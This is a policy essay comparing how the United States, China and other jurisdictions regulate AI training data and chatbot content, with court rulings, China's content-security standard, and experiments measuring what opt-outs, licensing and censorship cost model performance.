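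A threat to retaliate deters cheating less well when a breach stays hidden. A government could secretly break a data agreement for years, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention, although leaks and lawsuits would probably expose some violations. OpenAI's use of a pirate library came to light partly because US courts can make companies hand over records. Foreign governments can't count on a similar process in China.

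Limits on dangerous answers are easier to check, at least once a model is public. British and American government testers have already measured how readily Chinese models help with hacking or answer sensitive biological questions, and they didn't need Beijing's permission. Chinese testers could do the same with American models. Outside testers couldn't examine models that a developer keeps for internal use, though, and passing a test proves only that the testers failed to get a dangerous answer. Even so, these limits most need an agreement, because the harm crosses borders, and they are also the easiest for outsiders to monitor.

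### Agreeing on what a model may say

Negotiators would have to define "dangerous", a word governments use very differently. Most would probably agree that instructions for making nerve agents are dangerous. China might also want to include material it thinks threatens public order, and other governments could have their own lists. A broad promise to prevent "security risks" would let each of them present censorship as compliance with an international agreement. Existing treaties would do little to stop this, as the ruling on banned books shows, because copyright law already recognises a government's power to suppress a work.

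Censorship could spread without a treaty too. If companies sometimes adopt the strictest market's rule everywhere to save money, a company that wanted Chinese customers might make its chatbot evasive about Chinese politics for all its users. Local filters make this less likely, because they are cheap. An agreement that required the same answers in every country would rule out those filters.

For political subjects, different national rules may be better than shared ones. When Google and Meta left China rather than accept its requirements, Chinese users lost their services, but the companies didn't have to apply Chinese rules to everyone else. An agreement to restrict topics would be safest if it listed specific weapons and left out public order. Hacking would be hard to include even in a short list, because security staff need many of the same answers as attackers.

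## Are rival developers less restricted?

China has rules on copyright, opt-outs, personal data and chatbots' answers on political topics. Some are stricter than their American counterparts, though the Chinese authorities enforce some much more strictly than others. But much of the case for loosening American rules depends on the claim that Chinese developers have, in OpenAI's words, "unfettered access to data".

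### The rules in five jurisdictions

| | Copyright in training data | Opt-outs | Personal data | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Fair use, decided case by case | No federal law gives them general force | No general federal privacy law, though some states have one | No rule for public chatbots, but a neutrality rule for models sold to federal agencies |
| **China** | A closed list of exceptions that doesn't mention training | A national standard tells developers to respect them | Consent, with leeway for information already public | Answers must respect "core socialist values", and officials test models before release |
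| **EU** | An exception for text and data mining | Binding on commercial developers | Every use needs a legal basis, including uses of public information | No required political line, but some countries ban speech such as Holocaust denial |
| **Japan** | A broad exception for uses that don't involve enjoying the work | No general right to opt out | Consent for sensitive data, a stated purpose for the rest | No rule specific to chatbots |
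| **Singapore** | An exception for computer analysis if the developer has lawful access | A contract can't override the exception | Consent, except for publicly available data | No general rule for chatbots, but ministers can order corrections of online falsehoods |

Of the five, Japan and Singapore give developers the clearest permission to train on copyrighted work. Japan's exception, in force since 2019, covers commercial developers unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Singapore's 2021 law lets a developer copy whole works for computer analysis, but the developer can't bypass a paywall and generally can't use copies it knows are pirated.

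No Japanese company makes a model that competes with the best American or Chinese ones, even though Japanese developers had favorable rules on training data early on. This suggests that chips, money and engineers matter more than permission to train, but the comparison is crude because the countries differ so much in those resources.

### What Chinese copyright law requires

China's main regulation on chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect in August 2023 and is less strict than the draft from that April. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China but don't cover research or tools that a company uses only internally.

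Article 7 requires developers to train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Mondaq's *Copyright infringement risks and judicial practices* takes this to mean that a developer needs either the copyright owner's permission or a fair use exception. But the Measures don't settle whether unlicensed training infringes copyright, so how strict the duty is depends on copyright law.

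Read literally, China's Copyright Law is stricter than American copyright law. An American judge can excuse a new kind of use by weighing the four fair use factors. The Chinese law instead lists 13 situations in which someone may use a work without permission, and training hardly fits any of them, according to Mondaq's *Exploring Compliance Pathways For Intellectual Property In Large Model Training Data*. The last item covers other circumstances provided by laws and regulations, but no law or regulation has yet added training.

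The Chinese lawyers Cai and Qiu (2026) conclude in their compliance guide for AI developers, *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, that unlicensed training can't qualify for a copyright exception. China has written the three-step test from international copyright treaties into its own law, and they think training fails the first step because it isn't one of the listed special cases. They also treat training on data from illegal sources as infringement.

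Some Chinese scholars disagree, and *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of their theories. One is that a model breaks works into fragments and analyses them statistically, so it never uses the expression that copyright protects. The other is that loading a work briefly into a computer's memory isn't legally copying. This second theory would be little help to a developer that keeps its dataset on hard drives, because storing works permanently probably counts as copying.

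In a 2011 policy document, China's Supreme People's Court told judges they could weigh factors much like the American ones where innovation really required it. Cai and Qiu report that lawyers still dispute whether this lets a judge go beyond the statutory list.

### The Ultraman and Medusa cases

Chinese courts have so far avoided ruling that training is illegal. Their best-known cases concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a website operator to pay 10,000 yuan because its image generator produced pictures of Ultraman. The operator used another company's model, and the court didn't assess the model's training.

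A more relevant case, in Hangzhou, was brought against the operator of a platform where users could train LoRA models, small add-ons that teach an existing image generator a particular character or style. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained add-ons on them and published the add-ons so that other users could generate new Ultraman images.

In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement. It awarded 30,000 yuan, or about $4,200 by the estimate of Hogan Lovells, and ordered the platform to delete the infringing images and add-ons. The company with the rights to Ultraman had also wanted the platform to delete all other Ultraman material and data. The court refused, and in explaining why, it discussed training in general. It reasoned that AI training mainly analyses earlier works to learn their ideas, style and patterns,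 and keeps the works only temporarily. Training can therefore be fair use if there is no evidence of any of the following:

- The purpose of the training is to use the original expression in the work.
- The training has interfered with normal use of the work.
- The training has unreasonably harmed the copyright owner's legitimate interests.

These conditions favour developers, because a copyright owner will rarely have evidence of what went on inside a company's training run.

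Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* calls it the first Chinese judgment to find that AI training is fair use. Ran and colleagues read it much more narrowly. They point out that nobody had shown the platform trained its own base model on Ultraman, and that the court mentioned fair use only when rejecting the request to delete everything. The passage that Cai and Qiu quote discusses AI training in general, so it gives developers some support. But training by a developer wasn't at issue, and a later court could easily treat the passage as an aside. The appeal court upheld the judgment in December 2024 and expressly declined to discuss fair use, since the copyright owner had appealed on other grounds.

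A Shanghai appeal may help developers more. A user surnamed Li trained two LoRA models on more than 20 pictures of Medusa, a character from the Chinese series *Battle Through the Heavens*, then published and sold the models. On 29 April 2026 the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the finding that Li had infringed copyright but cleared the platform he had used, as MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reported in May.

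According to Cai and Qiu, the court reasoned that feeding the pictures into the add-on did not by itself infringe copyright. Infringement occurred only when the trained add-on produced an image substantially similar to the original, because only then could other people see the work. The court also noted that a LoRA model stores compressed statistics, not the pictures themselves, and may not be able to reproduce them.

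If Chinese courts applied this reasoning to large language models, a developer could train on almost anything as long as its chatbot didn't reproduce protected text. That would be looser than American law, under which copying a work into a dataset normally infringes copyright unless fair use excuses it. But Li's add-ons were tiny compared with a language model, and he had chosen every picture himself. Cai and Qiu think the existing cases can't show how courts would treat a developer that pretrains a model on its own data. Chinese rulings also don't bind other courts, as Ran and colleagues note.

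### No settled national rule in China

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions to guide judges in AI disputes, but it left open how courts should treat unlicensed training. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the court acknowledged significant disagreement and decided that judges needed more experience first.

Under the guidance, people who claim that an AI system harmed them must generally prove that the company was at fault. The court chose this rule partly to avoid discouraging innovation. But a developer that denies infringing copyright may have to produce evidence of its data sources and training records, which could make up for some of the disadvantage that copyright owners face under the Hangzhou conditions.

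China's copyright regulator wants to go further in the developers' favour. In its plan for 2026–2030, it aims to "promote the establishment of a fair use system for AI training data", according to National Law Review's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan for Copyright Work Calls for AI Training Data*. The plan doesn't specify what the system would allow, and the regulator also expects copyright organisations to start licensing works for training. Opinion within China is divided. In July 2026 Hu Kaizhong, a law professor who also holds a post at a research centre of the regulator, argued that most AI training in China fails the legal test for fair use, according to MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026).

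### American rulings on training

American law is also unsettled, but its courts have gone further towards an answer, and they have considered training by the developers themselves.

In one of the two California rulings of June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of language models on books was fair use because it turned the books into something very different. He also approved of Anthropic buying printed books and scanning them. But he held that fair use didn't excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million books from pirate libraries and keeping them as a permanent collection.

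In the other case, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, mainly because they had argued it badly. He thought a model could flood the market with competing books and so reduce what human authors earn, but the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence that this had happened. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, so other authors with better evidence might win.

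Anthropic's settlement over the pirated books received final approval in July 2026 and ended the case, so no higher court reviewed Alsup's view that training is fair use.

In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on a legal search tool that ROSS Intelligence had trained on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing legal database. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling leaves open whether training chatbots on copyrighted work is fair use. It does show that training isn't automatically fair use, especially when the product competes with its source.

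The consolidated cases against OpenAI in New York could decide much more. The judge there doesn't have to follow the California rulings or the Third Circuit's, because New York is in a different federal circuit. If OpenAI lost on training itself, American developers would be much more likely to lose access to data.

### Opt-outs and personal data

China now has something similar to the EU's opt-out, which Lehane counted among the handicaps that benefit China. Under the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, developers may not collect material that someone has expressly placed off limits, for example in a robots.txt file. To check compliance, an assessor draws 100 items from a sample of the data that the developer collected itself, and none may be off limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity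 Technology* (2026).

No general federal law in the United States requires developers to follow robots.txt. An American company that ignores a robots.txt file may still face a copyright suit, but the Chinese rule on this point is stricter on paper.

The same is true of personal data. The Chinese standard calls for consent before a developer trains on personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. The Supreme People's Court is more lenient about information that people have made public themselves or that has lawfully become public. Developers may generally train on it within a reasonable scope unless the person has objected, but they need consent if the use would significantly affect that person's rights. Judges should consider how sensitive the information is and whether the person could have expected such a use.

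American developers face no comparable national rule, and state privacy laws mostly exclude information that is already public. European law is stricter than Chinese or American law. It covers public information too, so a developer that copies a forum post about someone's illness needs a legal basis and must also follow the strict rules on health data. If China's rules on personal data give its developers any advantage, it is therefore over European companies, not American ones.

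### How China controls political answers

No American rule restricts political content nearly as much as the Chinese rules do. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 turns the general duty to respect "core socialist values" into a detailed procedure, starting with 31 risks that developers must look for in both their data and their models' answers. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

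| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, separatism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
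| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for instance in medicine |

The standard requires developers to check a random sample of a source before collecting text from it. If more than 5% of the content involves any risk from the first four categories, they must not use the source. They must take another sample after collection and apply the same limit. Intellectual property infringement is one of the listed risks, so a pirate library should fail the first check. Developers that use foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the standard gives no ratio.

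The developer then removes illegal and harmful material with keyword searches, automated classifiers and human checks. Assessors inspect at least 4,000 items by hand, 96% of which must be clean. They also run an automated check on at least a tenth of the data, 98% of which must be clean.

The standard requires the developer to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for this work and update it at least once a week. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and at least 100 for each form of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for copyright or privacy.

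The developer also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of those risks. This threshold applies before any external filter removes bad answers, so the developer has to build much of the censorship into the model itself.

Another set of at least 500 questions covers political and discriminatory subjects that the model should refuse to discuss. A further 500, which it should answer, cover subjects such as China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs". These prevent a developer from passing the test with a chatbot that refuses to say anything about China. The developer must update all these questions at least once a month. The 2024 draft required models to refuse more than 95% of the forbidden questions, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter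 ChinaTalk.

To get permission to launch, developers submit their keyword list, their test questions and the rules they give to the people who label their data. Officials then get access to the model and run their own tests. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Bit Wise describes compliance as necessary for a licence, though not enough to guarantee one.

After launch, the developer has to screen what users type, employ people to monitor the service, and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. It must also reassess the model after important updates. All this takes staff and time, and the censorship may also affect the quality of the answers.

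### The American order on ideological neutrality

The United States has one federal rule about the politics of AI models. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

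The order isn't entirely neutral, since it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It could also influence what ordinary users read, because a company that wants government contracts might adjust the model it sells to everyone rather than pay to maintain a separate version.

The American neutrality requirement applies only to AI that the federal government buys, so a developer that refuses to comply loses federal customers but can still offer its model to the public. Developers can largely meet the requirement by disclosing the instructions they give their models. In China, a developer that fails the government's political tests can't legally launch a public chatbot at all. American courts would probably strike down a law that imposed similar tests on public chatbots, because the constitution protects speech.

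### How strictly China enforces its rules

Chinese developers run the standard's tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but Bit Wise reports that practically none had done so. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who said a company could train on forbidden data and hide this from the regulator. Several Chinese lawyers said the requirements on copyright and on tracing data are hard to enforce. In the introduction to its translation, CSET also questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition between Chinese developers.

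Enforcement of the political rules seems much tighter. NetEase, a Chinese company that helps others comply, says provincial regulators often demand better results than the standard requires. It recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and showing that the model refuses at least 97% of the forbidden ones.

This difference makes sense, because a chatbot's answers are easier to check than its training data and matter more to the government. Developers have encouraged officials to focus on answers. In April 2024 Alibaba asked for "a more open attitude" to training data, with most of the remaining controls applied to outputs. Chinese developers evidently consider their own access to data restricted, and they complain to Beijing about it in much the same way that American developers complain to Washington.

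### Pirated books in both countries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all used pirate libraries, as has DeepSeek. So far, American copyright law hasn't stopped American developers from getting pirated books.

Anthropic paid far more in total, though, because American procedure let lawyers combine the claims for all the books into one case, while in Hangzhou one company sued over one character. The Hangzhou court's award for Ultraman was higher than the roughly $3,000 Anthropic paid for each book, although it concerned a famous character and included the owner's expenses.

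China's new guidance on evidence may eventually help authors find out what developers copied, as court-ordered disclosure has in the United States. Until a developer faces a large case in China over its pretraining data, a Chinese company can reasonably expect to pay much less than an American one for using pirated books.

### Which developers are freer

On copyright, Chinese developers are probably freer in practice, even though their statute is less permissive. Their lower risk of a ruinous lawsuit gives them a cost advantage. They would also have better access to training data if American courts rejected fair use for training while China continued to tolerate training on copyrighted work. OpenAI was warning about that hypothetical case when it said the race would be "effectively over."

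On opt-outs and personal data, American developers have fewer formal limits than Chinese ones, and European developers have the most. Weak enforcement in China may cancel out much of the difference between the American and Chinese rules, but there is little evidence that it puts American developers at a disadvantage.

American and European developers are freer than Chinese developers on political subjects. Chinese developers need official approval to offer a chatbot to the public, and the rules they must meet are detailed and well enforced. Western developers don't face this burden at home, so any comparison of regulatory burdens should include it.

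Dangerous topics are the clearest case in which Chinese developers are less restricted. An early version of the Chinese standard, issued in February 2024, told developers to pay attention to whether their models could help create malware or biological and chemical weapons. Bit Wise found that this passage was missing from the May 2024 draft. The final standard lists 31 risks, including the promotion of terrorism, but none mentions such weapons. American developers are more cautious on these topics mostly by choice, so the US government would have few federal rules to repeal if it wanted to match China.

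## What limits on training data cost a model

The case for matching less restricted rivals depends on the assumption that a model gets noticeably worse when its developer respects other people's rights over data. The earlier estimates of delay used a rough rule about the amount of data, but researchers have also tested the assumption directly by training models with and without the disputed text.

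Such experiments measure lost capability. A developer that respects rights may also have to pay licence fees, and one that can't tell what the law requires faces legal risk as well. A rival that avoids both has more money to spend, which is a different advantage from having better data.

### The data compliance gap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of opt-outs. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive whose crawler obeys each site's robots.txt file when it visits. Many owners added opt-outs after those visits, so the researchers checked the files as they stood in January 2025 and dropped every page that by then blocked AI crawlers such as OpenAI's, which removed 8% of the text.

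The data compliance gap is the score of a model trained on the full collection minus the score of an otherwise identical model trained on the reduced one. A positive gap means that compliance makes the model worse. Fan and colleagues measured it in two ways:

- **Training from scratch.** They trained one model on each collection. This gives the exact gap but requires a complete training run for every comparison.
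- **Adding the excluded data late.** They trained a model on compliant text, then finished its training in several versions, some with excluded text mixed back in. This is cheaper and gives an approximate gap. It also resembles what happens when a developer licenses disputed text late in training.

For the first method, the researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Across ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without regard to opt-outs averaged 42.5%, and the one trained in compliance with them averaged 42.8%. To simulate the whole news industry opting out, the researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the remaining text, and the average was 42.6%.

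The compliant model's small lead is probably due to chance. It comes from a single test, WinoGrande, in which a model chooses between two words to complete a sentence. Without WinoGrande, the model trained on the full collection averages 41.4% and the compliant model averages 41.1%. Models this small also do little better than guessing on some tests. Both scored 32% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, and about 20% on a commonsense test with five options. If both models are mostly guessing, we can't learn much from their scores about what the compliant model missed in training.

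Both models were also trained on the same amount of text. FineWeb-Edu contains far more than 100 billion tokens, so other pages replaced the missing ones in the compliant model's training data. The experiment therefore shows that those pages were easy to replace. A developer that has already used all the public text, as leading developers may soon have done, has no replacements.

### Where the losses appear

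On a more detailed test of factual knowledge, the compliant model did worse with facts from tables and lists, and with false statements written to mislead it. Fan and colleagues think this is because its training data lacked the scientific, medical and news sites that often block crawlers.

The second method showed lower performance in medicine. The table gives scores for models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, with excluded text from a particular field either added or left out during the last 100 billion.

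| Text in the final stage | Questions on biomedical research | Claims about health and science |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant only | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| Compliant plus excluded news | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| Compliant plus excluded maths and science | 61.6% | 45.6% |
| Compliant plus excluded medical sites | 63.0% | 46.9% |

The medical sites, such as WebMD, supplied about 10 billion tokens, against 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for maths and science, so their greater effect may come partly from the amount of text. When the researchers ran the same comparison on models trained on only 100 billion tokens, the medical text didn't help with the biomedical questions, so short experiments may miss some losses in performance.

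Leaving out news sites did little harm to model performance, partly because copies of their articles remained in the training data. People repost articles on blogs that don't block crawlers. After the researchers removed every site that had opted out, the share of documents containing a 50-word passage from the New York Times fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. An opt-out that barely affects models may also do little for publishers, and a rule that covered reposted copies would probably reduce performance more.

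### Opt-outs in larger models

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre applied opt-outs at a much larger scale when they trained the Apertus models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team checked the robots.txt files of up to two million websites and removed those that blocked crawlers from crawl data going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.

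They compared the results with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose developers don't release their training data.

| Model | General language tests | Factual knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4% | 58.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8% | 72.5% |

The smaller Apertus model is competitive, but the larger one has much less knowledge than its competitors. Opt-outs could be part of the reason, since a larger model can learn more from its training text and so loses more when some of it is removed. The language mix could also have contributed, as about 40% of the text was not in English. The team also found later that the large model's learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters, had probably been too low. Separating these causes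 would require training an identical 70-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered text, which nobody has done.

The newest versions narrow some of these gaps. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of both models, on 4 trillion tokens for the smaller and 2 trillion for the larger. On a different set of factual tests, the smaller model averages 43.5%, compared with 42.6% for OLMo 3 7B, an American model with public training data. The larger averages 47.3%, compared with 51.5% for OLMo 3 32B, which has less than half the parameters.

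Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is far ahead of both families, with 60.1% for its 9-billion-parameter model and 67.7% for its 27-billion-parameter model. Retroactive opt-outs probably explain little of that lead, because OLMo also trails Qwen by more than 16 points, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that dataset builders typically honour only the opt-outs in force when a crawler copied the page, if they honour any. But Qwen's developer may have had better private data, so differences in training data could still explain much of the lead.

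### Using only openly licensed text

A law stricter than an opt-out rule could require permission for every protected work. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) approximates the training data such a law would allow, with eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or licensed by its owners for anyone to use. The text includes research papers, court decisions, old books, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

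"The Common Pile v0.1" describes Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. Comma outperformed models of the same size, trained with the same amount of computation on unlicensed text, on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at programming. It did worse on everyday reasoning, perhaps because personal blogs and writing about hobbies and sports rarely carry an open licence.

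The comparison models were from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests, and the Common Pile contains far less text than that. When Kandpal and colleagues trained a second Comma on 2 trillion tokens, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. A permission rule therefore seems to weaken a model only slightly at the training budgets of a few years ago, but more as budgets outgrow the supply of licensed text.

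The shortage is worse outside English. *The German Commons* (2025) gathers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about 1% of the amount used to train Apertus. The paper says it is infeasible to ask every owner of text on the web for consent.

Developers can supplement limited training data with synthetic data, which is text written by another model. *MixtureVitae* (2025) combines permissively licensed text with synthetic examples of reasoning and instructions. Models trained on it beat those trained on other permissively licensed collections, by a margin that grows with model size. Limits on training data still weaken models somewhat, at least without synthetic data. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile that outperforms other openly trained models of its size but trails models trained on legally riskier text.

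### What pirated books add

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT without pirated books, but they can test whether it answers questions about those books more accurately than questions about other books. Jia and Nagaraj (2025) did this in *Cloze Encounters* with Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books for training language models. They asked models to fill in missing character names in short passages from 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3.

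The books in Books3 might also be the ones people discuss most online, so simply comparing them with other books could mislead. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the year of publication, which strongly affects whether a book is in Books3. If the year affects a model's answers only through a book's inclusion in Books3, differences between years show the effect of the pirated copy itself.

Researchers estimate that a book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 21–23% for OpenAI's models and by 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama. The effect was bigger for less popular books, because models can learn less about them from reviews and summaries. They conclude that owners of unusual material should have more bargaining power over licences.

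In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag objects to calling this test a measure of performance. Earlier researchers had used it to detect memorisation, and remembering a character's name has no necessary connection with translating or summarising well. Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test narrow. Their result is good evidence that pirated books leave a trace in a model, but it doesn't show that a country whose developers avoid such books would fall behind in science or defence.

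They found an effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama but not in the 8-billion one. If large models learn more from individual works than small ones do, Fan and colleagues' opt-out experiments, which used tiny models, may understate what a leading developer loses.

### Licence fees compared with computing

Money spent on licences can't go on chips, so it is fair to judge a licence fee against what a developer spends on computing. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the round assumptions that a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million.

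Developers also pay for experiments and for answering users' questions, so their total spending is much higher. The last column uses a hypothetical annual computing budget of $10 billion.

| Payment | Compared with one training run | Share of a $10 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Reddit's posts, reportedly $60 million a year | 43% | 0.6% |
| Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, $1.5 billion | Almost 11 runs | 15% |

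Jia and Nagaraj cite the price of licensing Reddit's data. That is a minor expense for a developer with a large budget, but it would take almost half the budget of a university or start-up that can afford only one training run. Licence fees may therefore do more to protect large companies from small ones than to help China overtake the United States.

The settlement was probably larger than the price of using books lawfully, since it resolved claims about piracy. A California judge approved of Anthropic buying and scanning printed books. At an assumed $20 a copy, 500,000 books would cost $10 million, not counting the scanning, which is less than 1% of the settlement.

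A duty to pay for all training data would be far more expensive. At the settlement's rate of $3,000 a book, the seven million books Anthropic downloaded would have cost $21 billion. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a training set even conservatively low wages would cost billions of dollars. The cost depends mostly on how many works the law makes developers pay for. A government worried about competition could set a lower rate or cover part of the cost itself.

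### The cost of not knowing the law

Unsettled law can hurt a developer even if it never loses a case. If the developer sees a 10% chance of a $10 billion judgment, its expected loss is $1 billion, whether or not the disputed data improved its model. It may also have to retrain a model or delay a product while it waits for the courts.

Loosening the law would remove the cost of legal uncertainty, but a clear duty to buy licences at a known price would also remove most of it. Companies that complain about uncertainty may therefore have a good case for a clear rule, but not necessarily for a permissive one.

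Even careful developers can't be certain that their data is free of protected work, because people sometimes repost such work under open licences they have no right to grant. This is known as licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues excluded several popular datasets because of it and checked the 1,000 largest websites in their web collection by hand, but they warn that some protected material may remain. Publishing a dataset also makes it easier for owners to find their work in it and object. Copyright complaints had already forced an earlier open collection, the Pile, offline. A developer that keeps its data secret avoids much of this trouble, so legal risk can disadvantage developers that publish their data as well as those that infringe copyright.

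### If more owners opt out

Most websites have not opted out of AI training. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary in October 2026 and found that 0.7% to 3.8% had opted out, depending on the country. Large sites opt out much more often. Lawenda cites an earlier audit of three training datasets that found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites supplying the most text, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

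The total could rise quickly, because owners often don't make the choice themselves. Website platforms and hosting companies write robots.txt files for their customers, and their default settings account for 78% of the Czech opt-outs on Lawenda's list and 71% of the Slovak ones. When a platform blocks AI training by default, between 60% and 95% of its sites have an opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% when owners have to switch the setting on. One large platform could therefore remove a lot of text from compliant training sets by changing a default.

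Fan and colleagues' removal of all news sites is a mild version of this scenario, since the two rounds of filtering together removed only about 12% of the text. By the rough rule used earlier, opt-outs that removed half of the text could set a developer back by the entire current American lead over China.

How a rule treats sites whose preferences are unknown matters even more. Xu and colleagues calculated the effect of two opt-out rules on MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images. Dropping pages from sites known to have opted out removes about 2% of the collection. Keeping only pages from sites whose robots.txt files the team had on record would have removed about 96%. A legislature choosing between similar rules could deprive developers of very little data or nearly all of it, although both rules would count as respecting owners' wishes.

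### Personal data, conversations and images

None of these experiments measures how much a strong privacy law would reduce a model's performance. The Apertus team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but left names and descriptions of people's illnesses in the text. A rule requiring consent for all personal information would remove far more, including much ordinary news and biography.

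Conversations with chatbots may be harder to replace than web pages. They show a developer what people ask for and where the chatbot's answers fail, and only the company that runs the chatbot has them. A law against training on them could weaken a model more than obeying robots.txt would, though part of the advantage of a rival not bound by that law would come from having more users.

The effects of data limits on image and audio abilities are also less well studied. Xu and colleagues gave Apertus 1.5 the ability to understand images and sound, and it is competitive with other fully open models, though specialised models are still better at visual perception and at transcribing English. The team attributes the model's weakness at reading text in images mainly to the coarse way it converts images into tokens. But the team couldn't apply opt-outs to every dataset, because some record only where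 an image is hosted and not the page its owner put it on. The effect of full compliance on image abilities is therefore unknown.

### Progress that doesn't depend on more text

Kaplan wrote in the same December article that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Apertus is a small example. In tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, changes to the design and training method improved efficiency by 30–40%, which seems large compared with an 8% loss of English text.

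Post-training can also improve a model a lot. Xu and colleagues trained the Apertus 1.5 models to prefer better answers, which raised average scores on their development tests by 5.5 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. Letting the smaller model reason at length before answering raised its mathematics scores by up to 20 points. These gains are much larger than any loss Fan and colleagues reported from opt-outs, though the two groups used different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

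Training methods that rely less on written text make an advantage in data a smaller part of what separates two developers, but they don't cancel it, because a rival can use them too. In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, for example, a model attempts problems and a program checks the results. This requires good problems and a lot of computing, but relatively little prose.

Synthetic data can let a developer that obeys every opt-out benefit from a less restricted developer's data, as downloading a foreign model does. Xu and colleagues, for example, used a Qwen model to critique the smaller Apertus model's answers in the last stage of Apertus's training. Kandpal and colleagues avoided synthetic data because nobody has established whether a developer may freely license text from a model trained on unlicensed work.

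These substitutes work best where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof or a piece of code. A computer can't easily check whether a treatment works or what happened in a particular court case, so models still have to learn such facts from text people have written. Fan and colleagues found the clearest loss in medicine.

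## What limits on permitted topics cost a model

Limits on permitted topics are meant to make a model less informative about certain subjects, whereas obeying training-data opt-outs might make it worse at a subject such as medicine only as a side effect. A topic limit makes a developer less competitive only if the model also gets worse at other things, or if the gaps lead customers to choose another model.

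Most of the evidence comes from China, where public chatbots have had to follow detailed political rules since 2023.

### What censorship does to answers

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

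| Model | Refused to answer in Chinese | Gave a completely inaccurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 0–3% | 6–10% |

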